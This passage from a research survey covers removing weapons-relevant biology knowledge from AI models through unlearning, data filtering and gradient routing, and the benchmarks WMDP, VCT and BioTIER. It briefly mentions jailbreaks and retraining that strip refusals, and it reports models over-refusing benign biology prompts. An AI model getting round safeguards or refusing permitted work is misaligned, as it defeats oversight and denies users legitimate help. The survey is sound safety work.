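# Separating hazardous from benign knowledge when removing it from AI models

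## What targeted removal is and why useful science gets caught in it

Targeted knowledge removal means taking dangerous knowledge out of an AI language model while keeping its other knowledge. Developers and academic groups have mostly tried it on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and to cyberattacks. Most of this knowledge also has legitimate uses, so researchers call it dual-use. A virologist working on a vaccine has to understand how a virus infects cells and how the immune system recognises it, and someone trying to make a weapon from a virus would have to understand much of the same.

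Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe the developer's choice as all-or-nothing. The developer can release a model with the knowledge and accept the risk of misuse, or withhold the model and give up its benefits. Removing the knowledge is meant to avoid that choice, but it can fail in two ways. It can remove too much, leaving a vaccine researcher with a model that is poor at ordinary virology. This is collateral damage, and a method that avoids it is selective. Removal can also take out too little, or merely hide the knowledge, so that someone with modest resources can recover it. A method that withstands such attempts is robust.

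### How knowledge gets into a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token. The loss measures the error, and is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. The program then uses the slope of the loss (the gradient) to work out which way to shift each weight to lower the loss, makes a small shift, and moves on to more text. Reflection AI used 23.8 trillion tokens for its Beam model, according to its *Beam Model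 Technical Report* (2026).

Nobody chooses which facts the model learns in this process. Knowing some virology helps a network predict virology papers, so training adjusts the weights to encode it, whether the papers concern vaccines or weapons. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that pretraining confers capabilities more or less indiscriminately and that later training only brings them out in a usable form. Average loss on a set of texts can also be used to test what a model has learned, since a model with high loss on virology papers has learned little virology.

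### Withholding knowledge and removing it

Most current safeguards leave the knowledge in a model's weights intact. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate models that screen users' prompts and the main model's output, and block whatever looks dangerous. Roland and colleagues describe both as behavioural layers on top of knowledge the model still has. A user who finds the right wording, called a jailbreak, can get past them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are even less protected because their users can retrain the refusals away and run the model without a classifier. The Center for AI Safety, the research non-profit behind one of the main unlearning projects, makes a similar point in *The WMDP Benchmark*, that a model that has learned to suppress an answer still contains it.

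Unlearning starts from a finished model and changes its weights again. The developer assembles a forget set, texts or questions that stand for the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which stands for what the model should keep. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, train the model to minimise a combined loss:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The forget term shrinks as the model's internal activity on the forget texts moves towards a fixed random pattern, which later layers of the network cannot use. The retain term grows when activity on the retain texts drifts from the original model's. A larger α gives the retain term more weight, so the model keeps more of the knowledge in the retain set but forgets less of what is targeted. Unlearning takes little compute compared with a new training run, but the retain term protects only the knowledge that the retain set represents.

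Data filtering happens before the model learns anything. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score every document in a training collection for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text. Companies already do some of this. In documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity material for its 2025 open-weight model. But each filtered collection yields a single model with a fixed set of abilities, so a second version, for example for a vetted laboratory, needs a second training run.

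Gradient routing keeps the hazardous text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. Roland and colleagues built a version with a small extra module for each dual-use field. On virology text, the training program always updates the virology module and keeps the general-purpose weights fixed for some or all of the batches. The model's knowledge of virology then ends up mostly in that module, which the developer can delete for the public and keep for trusted users. One training run with four modules gives sixteen possible versions of the model. The method is new, and the largest model in their experiments had 5 billion weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that the company has not used it in any production model.

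### Where the overlap lies

The benign knowledge most at risk is adjacent knowledge, which is closely related to the target. For example, introductory virology is adjacent to weapons-relevant virology. Target and adjacent knowledge can be entangled in the subject matter itself, in the documents that contain it, or in the network that learned it. Discussions of removal often conflate these three problems, which have different remedies.

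A single fact can support both beneficial and harmful uses. Some vaccines use a relatively harmless virus as a carrier, or vector. People who have been exposed to the carrier before may already be immune to it, which makes the vaccine less effective, so vaccine developers study how to get around that immunity. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, a policy paper on dual-use risk, warns that insights from such work could carry over to dangerous pathogens. *Insidious Insights* extends the warning to gene therapy and to cancer treatments that use viruses, fields that few people had thought of as biosecurity concerns. Better filters or training methods can't separate the two uses here, because both depend on the same knowledge. Somebody has to decide whether the model should have that knowledge, or which users should have access to it.

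A single document can contain both useful and hazardous knowledge. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis* discusses a team's synthesis of horsepox virus, a relative of the smallpox virus. The team suspected that the original smallpox vaccine had come from a horsepox strain, and hoped that horsepox would make a vaccine with fewer side effects than the current one. The work also raised dual-use concerns. A filter that works document by document must either keep or remove the whole of such a paper.

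A filter can do better by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, as Rathi and Radford do. They describe the gain in terms of precision (the share of removed material that was target material) and recall (the share of target material that was removed). To catch a few hazardous sentences, a document filter must also discard the harmless sentences around them, which lowers precision. Leaving the hazardous sentences in is not safe either, because a model can learn from small fragments. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scraps of French quoted in English documents.

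Entanglement in the network arises because one set of weights serves many purposes. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to vocabulary, sentence patterns and lines of reasoning that hazardous and benign tasks share. Weights that help predict the next word of a gene-therapy abstract also help with text about weaponising a virus, so an update meant to impair the model on the weapons text can also impair it on the abstract. Li and colleagues saw something like this when their method removed introductory virology along with expert virology. But a network trained differently on the same texts might keep hazardous and benign knowledge further apart, and gradient routing depends on this being possible.

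A drop in a model's virology score after removal doesn't show which of these caused it. Researchers don't yet know how much of the overlap better engineering could eliminate. Chen and colleagues leave open how far data interventions can single out harmful information, and Anthropic says some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

### WMDP, the usual test of what a model has lost

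Most of the published evidence on removal rests on two multiple-choice tests. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures the hazardous side. Li and colleagues, a consortium that included the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and a number of universities, released it in 2024 after spending more than $200,000 on it. It has 3,668 questions with four options each: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. (The first release had 4,157, so the earliest published scores refer to a somewhat different test.)

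A public test of real weapons knowledge would spread that knowledge, so the question writers asked about its precursors, neighbouring topics and components instead. They chose material more advanced than a textbook's but safe enough to publish. For example, research on making pathogens more transmissible is a precursor, and the separate parts of a cyberweapon are components. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team dropped any that a specialist flagged as sensitive.

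The evidence that the proxy tracks hazardous knowledge is encouraging but thin. Li and colleagues had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. However, this test covered only one model, and the withheld questions came from the same writing process as the public ones.

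The knowledge targeted for removal also includes useful science. Viral vector research accounts for 228 of WMDP's biology questions, or 18%, and Li and colleagues acknowledge its large benefits for treatments such as gene therapy. Reducing a model's score on the biology questions to chance therefore means deliberately removing some medical knowledge.

Scores need adjusting for guessing, which gets 25% on average on a four-option test. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scores 86.4% in biology, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Suppose a removal method reduced that to 40%. The model would appear to keep 40/86.4, or 46%, of its performance based on raw scores, but only (40 − 25)/(86.4 − 25), or 24%, of its performance above chance. Chen and colleagues use the second, fairer method for their multiple-choice tests, though it makes small changes look large when the original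 score was barely above 25%.

Even the corrected figure is based on the assumption that a right answer reflects knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option, which takes no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on the biology questions, 21 points above chance. They therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. They also built a version of 1,076 questions that never shows the model the options side by side.

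WMDP tests recall, and Li and colleagues note that a high-scoring model is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory. Li and colleagues consider a low score better evidence of safety, because a model without the background knowledge probably cannot help much. But this applies only when the model relies on what it learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information placed in the prompt.

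### MMLU, the usual test of what it has kept

Researchers check for collateral damage with MMLU, an older general test of 57 subjects, from law and history to college biology. The overall score is a poor measure of damage to adjacent knowledge, because a model could lose everything it knows about virology with little change in its average. The biology and virology scores matter more, but researchers disagree on how to interpret them. Li and colleagues treat the virology questions as knowledge that a good method should preserve, while O'Brien and colleagues leave them out of their measure of benign biology because the questions overlap too much with WMDP.

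Many of MMLU's virology questions are also flawed. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts re-check 100 questions from each subject and found errors in 57% of the virology sample, most often a wrong answer marked as correct. They estimate that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 60% on the virology questions as published and 91% on those without errors. If such a model lost all its virology knowledge and had to guess, its score would fall by 35 points on the published questions and by 66 on the error-free ones.

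## Whether the danger lies in a few details or in broad expertise

How much science a developer has to remove from a model depends on what a would-be attacker lacks, and the biosecurity literature offers two views of this. On the bottleneck view, most of the relevant biology is harmless or easy to find, and the danger lies in a few details that are harmful and hard to find. Removing those details would be enough, and the model would keep nearly all its knowledge of ordinary virology. On the broad-expertise view, a lack of general competence stops people, especially an inability to notice and fix failed experiments. Removing that competence from a model would also remove a good deal of ordinary virology.

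### The case for a few dangerous details

The bottleneck view draws on work about information hazards, meaning true information that someone could use to cause harm. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) gives the horsepox synthesis as an example. The team that synthesised horsepox published methods for synthesising poxviruses, and media coverage then spelled out the implications. Virologists had studied poxviruses for decades, so the new hazard was a particular method and the publicity about what it made possible.

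In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue that biological information is overtaking biological materials as the main security concern. One of their cases is botulinum toxin H, which researchers described in print in 2013 while withholding its genetic sequence. A narrow removal would do something similar to a model. Lewis and colleagues recommend considering how much new information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. This advice assumes that people can judge pieces of information more or less separately.

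SecureBio makes a similar assumption in BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts meant to guide decisions about what to exclude from training data and what a model should refuse. The prompts are supposed to separate information that could contribute to a catastrophe from the vast majority of biology, which science needs. Li and colleagues also think some biological knowledge is mainly useful for attack. They give the history of weapons programmes as an example, and expect that removing it from a model would have little effect on work on countermeasures.

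However, the literature on information hazards is mostly about scientific publishing, and the people best able to use a published method are trained scientists. A missing detail is the main obstacle only for someone who already has everything else the method requires.

### The case for broad expertise

The broad-expertise view rests on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't fully write down. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) describes it as the small decisions and troubleshooting steps that never appear in a paper's methods section. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* includes muscle memory and sense memory, which researchers pick up from hands-on mentors.

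Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, argues that biological weapons programmes have been slow and expensive and have rarely met their sponsors' expectations, however much they invested. Living organisms are sensitive to their surroundings and behave unpredictably, so a programme depends heavily on specialised knowledge. She considers the lack of people with this knowledge the greatest barrier, and argues that how an organisation manages these people also matters.

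The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, a common example, had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax as weapons, apparently without killing anyone. (It killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a chemical weapon.) The anthrax it released was a harmless vaccine strain. On the bottleneck view, the cult could be said to have lacked one crucial thing, but a competent team would probably have noticed the problem, so the case does little to settle the question.

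These programmes also failed before language models were available to help. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, argued that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of the tacit-knowledge barrier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports a more recent analysis, according to which the barrier was always overstated and current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Some of what people call tacit knowledge may be knowledge that could have been written down but wasn't.

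### What holds an actor back at each stage

Li and colleagues divide a biological weapons effort into three stages: ideation; a repeated cycle of designing, building and testing; and release. The kind of missing knowledge that holds an actor back changes from stage to stage.

Ideation, or planning an attack, depends mostly on separate facts that seem easy to get. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a class exercise at MIT in which chatbots named candidate pandemic pathogens within an hour. Later controlled studies found that chatbots gave little advantage over the internet. In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans. A developer could probably remove such facts from a model fairly cleanly, but doing so might not slow down anyone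 with a search engine.

At the design stage, the actor obtains a blueprint, such as a DNA sequence. For a known agent, this is one piece of information, which fits the bottleneck view. Designing a new agent is harder. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a new sequence is not necessarily pathogenic, and that an agent capable of mass harm would probably need several other traits. Judging whether a design has them takes broad knowledge of viruses and their hosts.

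Building requires protocols, reagents and equipment, and is probably the stage where tacit knowledge matters most. But it also has some of the best candidates for true bottlenecks. DNA synthesis turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule, so it is a natural place for a safeguard, and Esvelt wants virtually all commercial orders screened for hazardous sequences. A few facts about weaknesses in such screening could matter more than a whole textbook. WMDP has 135 biology questions on knowledge that could widen access to pathogens, including knowledge of these weaknesses. But Li and colleagues say their building-stage questions mostly cover things a low-skilled person could readily find online, so the public questions reveal little about rarer details.

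In testing, the actor measures a pathogen's properties and uses the results to revise the design. Anyone can look up how a standard measurement works, but working out why a sample gave a strange result takes experience that legitimate laboratories also need every day. Li and colleagues added no questions on releasing pandemic pathogens beyond what the history of bioterrorism already covers, because the subject was too sensitive. Public benchmarks therefore offer very little evidence about the release stage.

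The answer also depends on who the actor is. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, lone actors get information and troubleshooting help from AI but are limited by their expertise and by the physical work, while experts mainly gain speed and breadth. SecureBio saw something similar when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. The model tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical details, which SecureBio thought would limit its value to novices, though it might still help experienced people identify the chokepoints in their research. The view that the danger lies in a few details is more plausible for an expert who is missing only one of them than for a novice, who lacks nearly all the necessary knowledge and skill.

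A common objection to both views is that materials and equipment are the real constraint, so removing knowledge achieves little. Li and colleagues give three replies. Laboratory automation, outsourcing and community laboratories may make equipment easier to get. Some knowledge, such as knowledge of weaknesses in DNA screening, helps people get around constraints on equipment and reagents. Knowledge of more dangerous agents also raises the expected harm from an attack, even if other obstacles keep the chance of success low.

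The point about automation has some experimental support. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three laboratory experiments in which code written by an OpenAI model directed a robot to assemble DNA with the expected sequence. If robots take over more of the manual lab work, some skill that is now tacit becomes written instructions, which language models are good at producing. But the replies show only that knowledge matters, not that the relevant knowledge is compact enough to remove.

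### The Virology Capabilities Test

WMDP tests factual knowledge, so it is little help in measuring a model's ability to troubleshoot. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is meant to fill this gap with 322 questions on practical problems in virology laboratories, many of them with images. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that the questions often rely explicitly on tacit knowledge and that their answers are not supposed to be on the internet.

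In the version Reflection AI used, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct one and no others. Guessing at random on each statement would give the right answer 1 time in 16 for a question with four statements and 1 time in 1,024 for one with ten, compared with 1 time in 4 on WMDP.

| Who took the test | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | Full test | 22.1% |
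| Best model when the test came out in 2025 | Full test | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Full test | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full test | about 54% |
| Experts | 107 text-only questions | 21.1% |
| Beam | 107 text-only questions | 52.0% |
| GLM-5.2, the best of 13 open models | 107 text-only questions | 56.4% |

The GPT-5.6 Sol score comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-5.5 had already outscored every expert who took the test. The open models answered a later and slightly different set of questions, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with those on the full test, but they are also far above the experts' scores.

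Novices can use some of this ability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on tasks done entirely at a computer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the AI group scored 27.7% and the internet group 5.1%. Across all the tasks, AI roughly quadrupled the odds of a correct answer.

So models contain much supposedly tacit knowledge, at least in a form that lets them answer written questions. This counts against the strongest version of the broad-expertise view, which holds that text can't convey such knowledge at all. But it also makes narrow removal look harder, because advice on a failed experiment is useful for almost any purpose. SecureBio left overtly hazardous material out of its test, so a high score can't show whether an attacker lacks troubleshooting skill or some withheld detail.

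Reflection AI's results are weak evidence that specialised skill is partly separate from general skill. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, scored 59.3% on SecureBio's test of routine molecular biology and 50.5% on the virology test, while Beam scored 48.5% and 52.0%. If virology troubleshooting required only general laboratory competence, Kimi K3 should have been well ahead on both. But the virology test has only 107 questions, so each score on it has a standard error of about five points, and Kimi K3's lack of a lead there could easily be chance.

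### The trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence on laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to AI models and the internet and 76 access to the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, working on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The participants received goals but no protocols, and the models ran without safety classifiers.

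The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. At first sight, this strongly supports the view that hands-on skill is the barrier and that a model's knowledge makes little difference.

But the trial was too small to support such a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

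The AI group did better on more detailed measures. It had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of its members grew cells successfully, against 55.3% of the internet group. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

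Growing cells takes sterile technique and a trained eye, and researchers traditionally learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves, many more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some hands-on skills are therefore easier to acquire than the literature on tacit knowledge suggests, and removing knowledge from a language model won't affect people who learn them from videos.

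Assembling DNA went much worse, partly for reasons unrelated to manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the AI group's notebooks and chat transcripts. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a list, which only requires reading sequences. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right fragments in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. Of those 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

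People who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands, so 41% is probably too high an estimate for everyone else. Even so, much of the failure came from bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and expect a new trial could find a larger effect.

A specific piece of missing information stopped about half of the people who got as far as requesting materials, but this is weaker support for the bottleneck view than it appears. The information was the answer to a routine problem, which a model with good general knowledge of molecular biology can work out each time, so a developer could not have removed it by deleting a single fact. To stop a model from giving such answers, a developer would have to weaken a skill that laboratories use constantly.

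The trial is limited evidence about weapons. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, and all the participants were novices. The trial also compared AI with no AI, whereas a test of the two views would compare an intact model with one that had lost a narrow set of details. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the gain.

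### What a narrow removal would achieve

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a weapons effort has five stages, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, and a model makes success 2.5 times as likely. On the bottleneck view, nearly all of that gain might come from a few crucial details the model supplies at one stage, so removing them would bring the multiplier back to about 1. On the broad-expertise view, the model might improve the chances at every stage by a factor of 1.2, which also gives 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Removing its help at one stage would still leave 1.2⁴, or about 2.1.

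If the bottleneck view is right, removing a narrow set of details from a model should barely change its scores on MMLU's biology questions and the Virology Capabilities Test, but should make it much less useful to someone attempting the dangerous task. Public tests would show almost none of this safety benefit, since nobody can publish the details. Someone who obtained those details elsewhere could also get around the protection by putting them in the prompt.

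If the broad-expertise view is right, the scores would look the same, but the model would remain almost as useful to an attacker. Anthropic's report that narrow filtering had only small effects is at least consistent with this view. To make a real difference, a removal would have to be broad enough to lower the model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, and legitimate virologists would then lose much of the help they now get from the model.

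## Drawing the line in biology

Biosecurity experts haven't settled whether the danger lies in a few details or in broad expertise, but a developer still needs a rule for classifying each text, question or DNA sequence as hazardous or benign before removing anything. The published rules for biology sort by topic, by level of detail, by organism, or by function, meaning what the knowledge enables someone to do. Intent separates a vaccine designer from an attacker more reliably than any of these, but a removal method can't use it, because the same virology paper is useful to both. Developers can consider intent only afterwards, when they decide who gets a version of the model that still has the knowledge.

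### WMDP's green, yellow and red

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three categories by how close its topic is to a weapon. Green is general biology, such as the role of mitochondria in a cell. Yellow is expert-level virology, including reverse genetics, the techniques for reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. Red is direct weapons knowledge, such as a cookbook for smallpox. They want to remove red knowledge and keep green, and they plan to do this by removing yellow, the category that all the questions in their WMDP benchmark come from.

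Targeting related knowledge instead of the red knowledge itself keeps the benchmark safe to publish, but it assumes that the red knowledge depends on the related knowledge. Li and colleagues expect a model that has lost the research on enhancing pathogens to lose much of what it would need to help develop a new virus. Entanglement would then help the developer, because removing the foundations would also remove the red knowledge built on them. This is plausible for hazards that build on expert virology, but less so for a self-contained fact, which a model could keep after losing the virology around it.

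Academics and technical consultants decided what counted as yellow, with advice from outside biosecurity experts. They concentrated on offensive knowledge and mostly left out defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols, since removing it could hurt legitimate users. Even so, the rule tends to remove too much. Vaccine makers also use reverse genetics, for example to prepare strains for flu vaccines, and a model without yellow knowledge can't help them do this.

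### BioTIER's three tiers

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, try to draw a narrower line. Their benchmark sorts its prompts into three tiers:

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers a few narrow subjects, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens or get around the screening of DNA orders. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing this material from training data and refusing it to all general users.
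- Biomedical DURC, short for dual-use research of concern (149 prompts), covers detailed methods for engineering, measuring and repeatedly growing viruses. Verified scientists should have access to it.
- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers everything a model should always answer. Ten of its 24 themes lie close to the boundary and include virology, biosafety and bioweapons, but the prompts ask only for harmless, general or widely known information.

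BioTIER sorts knowledge by topic and then by level of detail, so a single topic can include both hazardous and benign knowledge. SecureBio developed the tiers with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, experts at MIT and others. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and reviewers had to reach consensus on each one over three rounds.

Marshall and colleagues then ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. A model was correct if it refused prompts from the upper two tiers and gave a substantive answer to the rest. Refusal rates on the upper tiers ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. The benign prompts these two refused were mostly from themes close to the boundary rather than from general biology.

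Models also failed to refuse dangerous prompts. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in one Catastrophe Avoidance theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety. Only 10 of the 398 upper-tier prompts drew a refusal from every model in at least seven of ten attempts. Different developers' safeguards evidently overlap on very few dangerous requests.

Models also differed in which kinds of prompts they refused. In a statistical analysis, the overall tendency to refuse explained 61% of the variation between models. The next largest pattern, at 10%, reflected whether a prompt was practical or conceptual. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, which suggests that their refusals depend more on a question's topic and less on its level of detail.

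These lines can move within weeks. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the upper tiers rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. The share of benign prompts each model answered changed by at most about two percentage points. Gemini's result is encouraging because it shows that a developer can block many more dangerous requests while refusing almost no more benign ones.

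But removing knowledge is harder than refusing requests, because dangerous and benign answers partly draw on the same knowledge. A safeguard can respond to the wording of a request, so it can refuse to give a detailed protocol and still explain the principle behind it. Removal acts on the knowledge that both answers share. BioTIER's benign prompts are also shorter and more conceptual on average than the dangerous ones, so a model could score fairly well by refusing long, practical requests. The scores therefore probably overstate how cleanly a developer could remove the top tier from a model.

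### Leaving out whole groups of organisms

Identifying an organism is easier than identifying a dangerous level of detail, because sequence databases usually record where a sequence came from. Some developers of biological AI models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of prose, have used these records to decide which sequences to leave out of the training data. Such precautions are rare. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,100 biological AI models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse.

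Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, on sequences from across the tree of life (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). They kept viruses that infect bacteria but left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi.

ESM3 is a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. For the smaller version that anyone can download, the company removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

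Brixi and colleagues checked the effect on Evo 2 in several ways. They measured its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that gave each of DNA's four letters an equal chance would have a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's perplexity was high on viruses that were not in its training data. To test whether the model could predict the effects of mutations, Brixi and colleagues compared how much each mutation lowered the probability Evo 2 gave to a sequence with laboratory measurements of how well the mutated protein worked. For proteins from viruses that infect humans, they found no correlation. When they tried to generate such proteins with the model, the results were effectively random.

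Evo 2 still seems to perform well in other areas of biology. On the same kind of mutation test, it was competitive with leading protein models for bacterial and human proteins. A classifier built on it also achieved state-of-the-art results on variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. However, these comparisons with other models don't show how much better Evo 2 might have been if its training data had included the missing viruses. For ESM3, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports a noticeable drop on virus benchmarks after the exclusion.

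That drop also harms legitimate research, because vaccine designers also need to know which mutations a viral protein can tolerate, and Evo 2 can't predict this. The exclusion was partly reversible too, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that researchers restored a modest part of the missing ability through further training.

A rule that filters data by organism removes some harmless data and keeps some hazardous data. Evo 2's rule excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, including plant viruses and the harmless viruses used in gene therapy, but it doesn't exclude disease-causing bacteria. Developers can also reach opposite decisions from the same facts about organisms. *Protein Set Transformer*, which presents a model of viral genomes, kept human viruses in the training data, arguing that they made up only 0.2% of the viruses there and so probably had little influence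 on what the model learned.

### Sorting by function

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of AI models should not rely on lists of organisms. Lists set clear boundaries that are easy to follow, but biotechnology increasingly uses parts of some organisms to give new traits to others, so a dangerous design may not match any organism on a list. A list can also give people false confidence that anything missing from it is safe.

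Pannu and colleagues sort biological risks by what a model can do. Their table starts from 13 experimental outcomes that US research policy had already singled out, and gives examples of AI capabilities that could produce each one. Nine outcomes concern pathogens and toxins in general, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, widening its range of hosts, or making it harder to detect. The other four concern pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and Pannu and colleagues want developers to test first for capabilities that could produce these. They give toxins and non-contagious agents lower priority because the harm from them can't spread uncontrollably.

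Function is closer to the danger than topic or organism, but harder to judge. Pannu and colleagues describe the capabilities they list as generic and leave governments and developers to turn them into standard tests. Hanke and colleagues point out that some models, such as EVEScape, which predicts viral mutations that escape immunity, have an obvious purpose. The abilities of a general-purpose biological model are much harder to foresee before training.

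Many of the listed functions also have benign uses. One example in the table is using a pathogen's genome to model how a disease would spread with and without containment measures. Public-health agencies would want the same ability in an outbreak. Hanke and colleagues give the example of a model that designs antibodies against influenza, which could also help someone make a virus attach better to human cells. Removing either function would take it away from legitimate users as well as malicious ones.

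### Biosecurity data levels

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, combine organism and function in a proposal published in Science. It would restrict access to some new biological data before developers can train on it. More than 100 researchers had called for data controls in general after a 2025 conference at Asilomar in California. The companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues gives provisional definitions for five levels:

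| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biology |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | Host range, spread between species, stability and evasion of detection, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Transmissibility, severity, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans |
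| 4 | How variants exceed known natural strains in transmissibility, severity or immune evasion, for families likely to cause human pandemics |

Level 0 would have no restrictions, and the controls would tighten with each level. For the most sensitive data, researchers would run their code in a secure computing environment and take out only results that had passed a check. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview with Jassi Pannu, an author of the proposal, estimates that about 1% of data would face restrictions.

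Expert panels would refine the definitions and decide on exceptions. Hanke and colleagues suggest using both the data levels and the list of capabilities to decide which planned models need a safety review. They argue that applying the data levels requires less subjective judgement, because developers know what data they plan to use but have to guess what the model will be able to do.

The levels depend on the assumption that a model's abilities closely follow the type of data it learned from. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that plain genetic sequences reveal much less about a virus's behaviour than laboratory measurements of function do. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, level 1 data could give a model level 3 abilities, and the scheme would need revision. The levels also classify datasets, but a language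 model can learn about the same experiments from the text of a paper.

### Three borderline subjects

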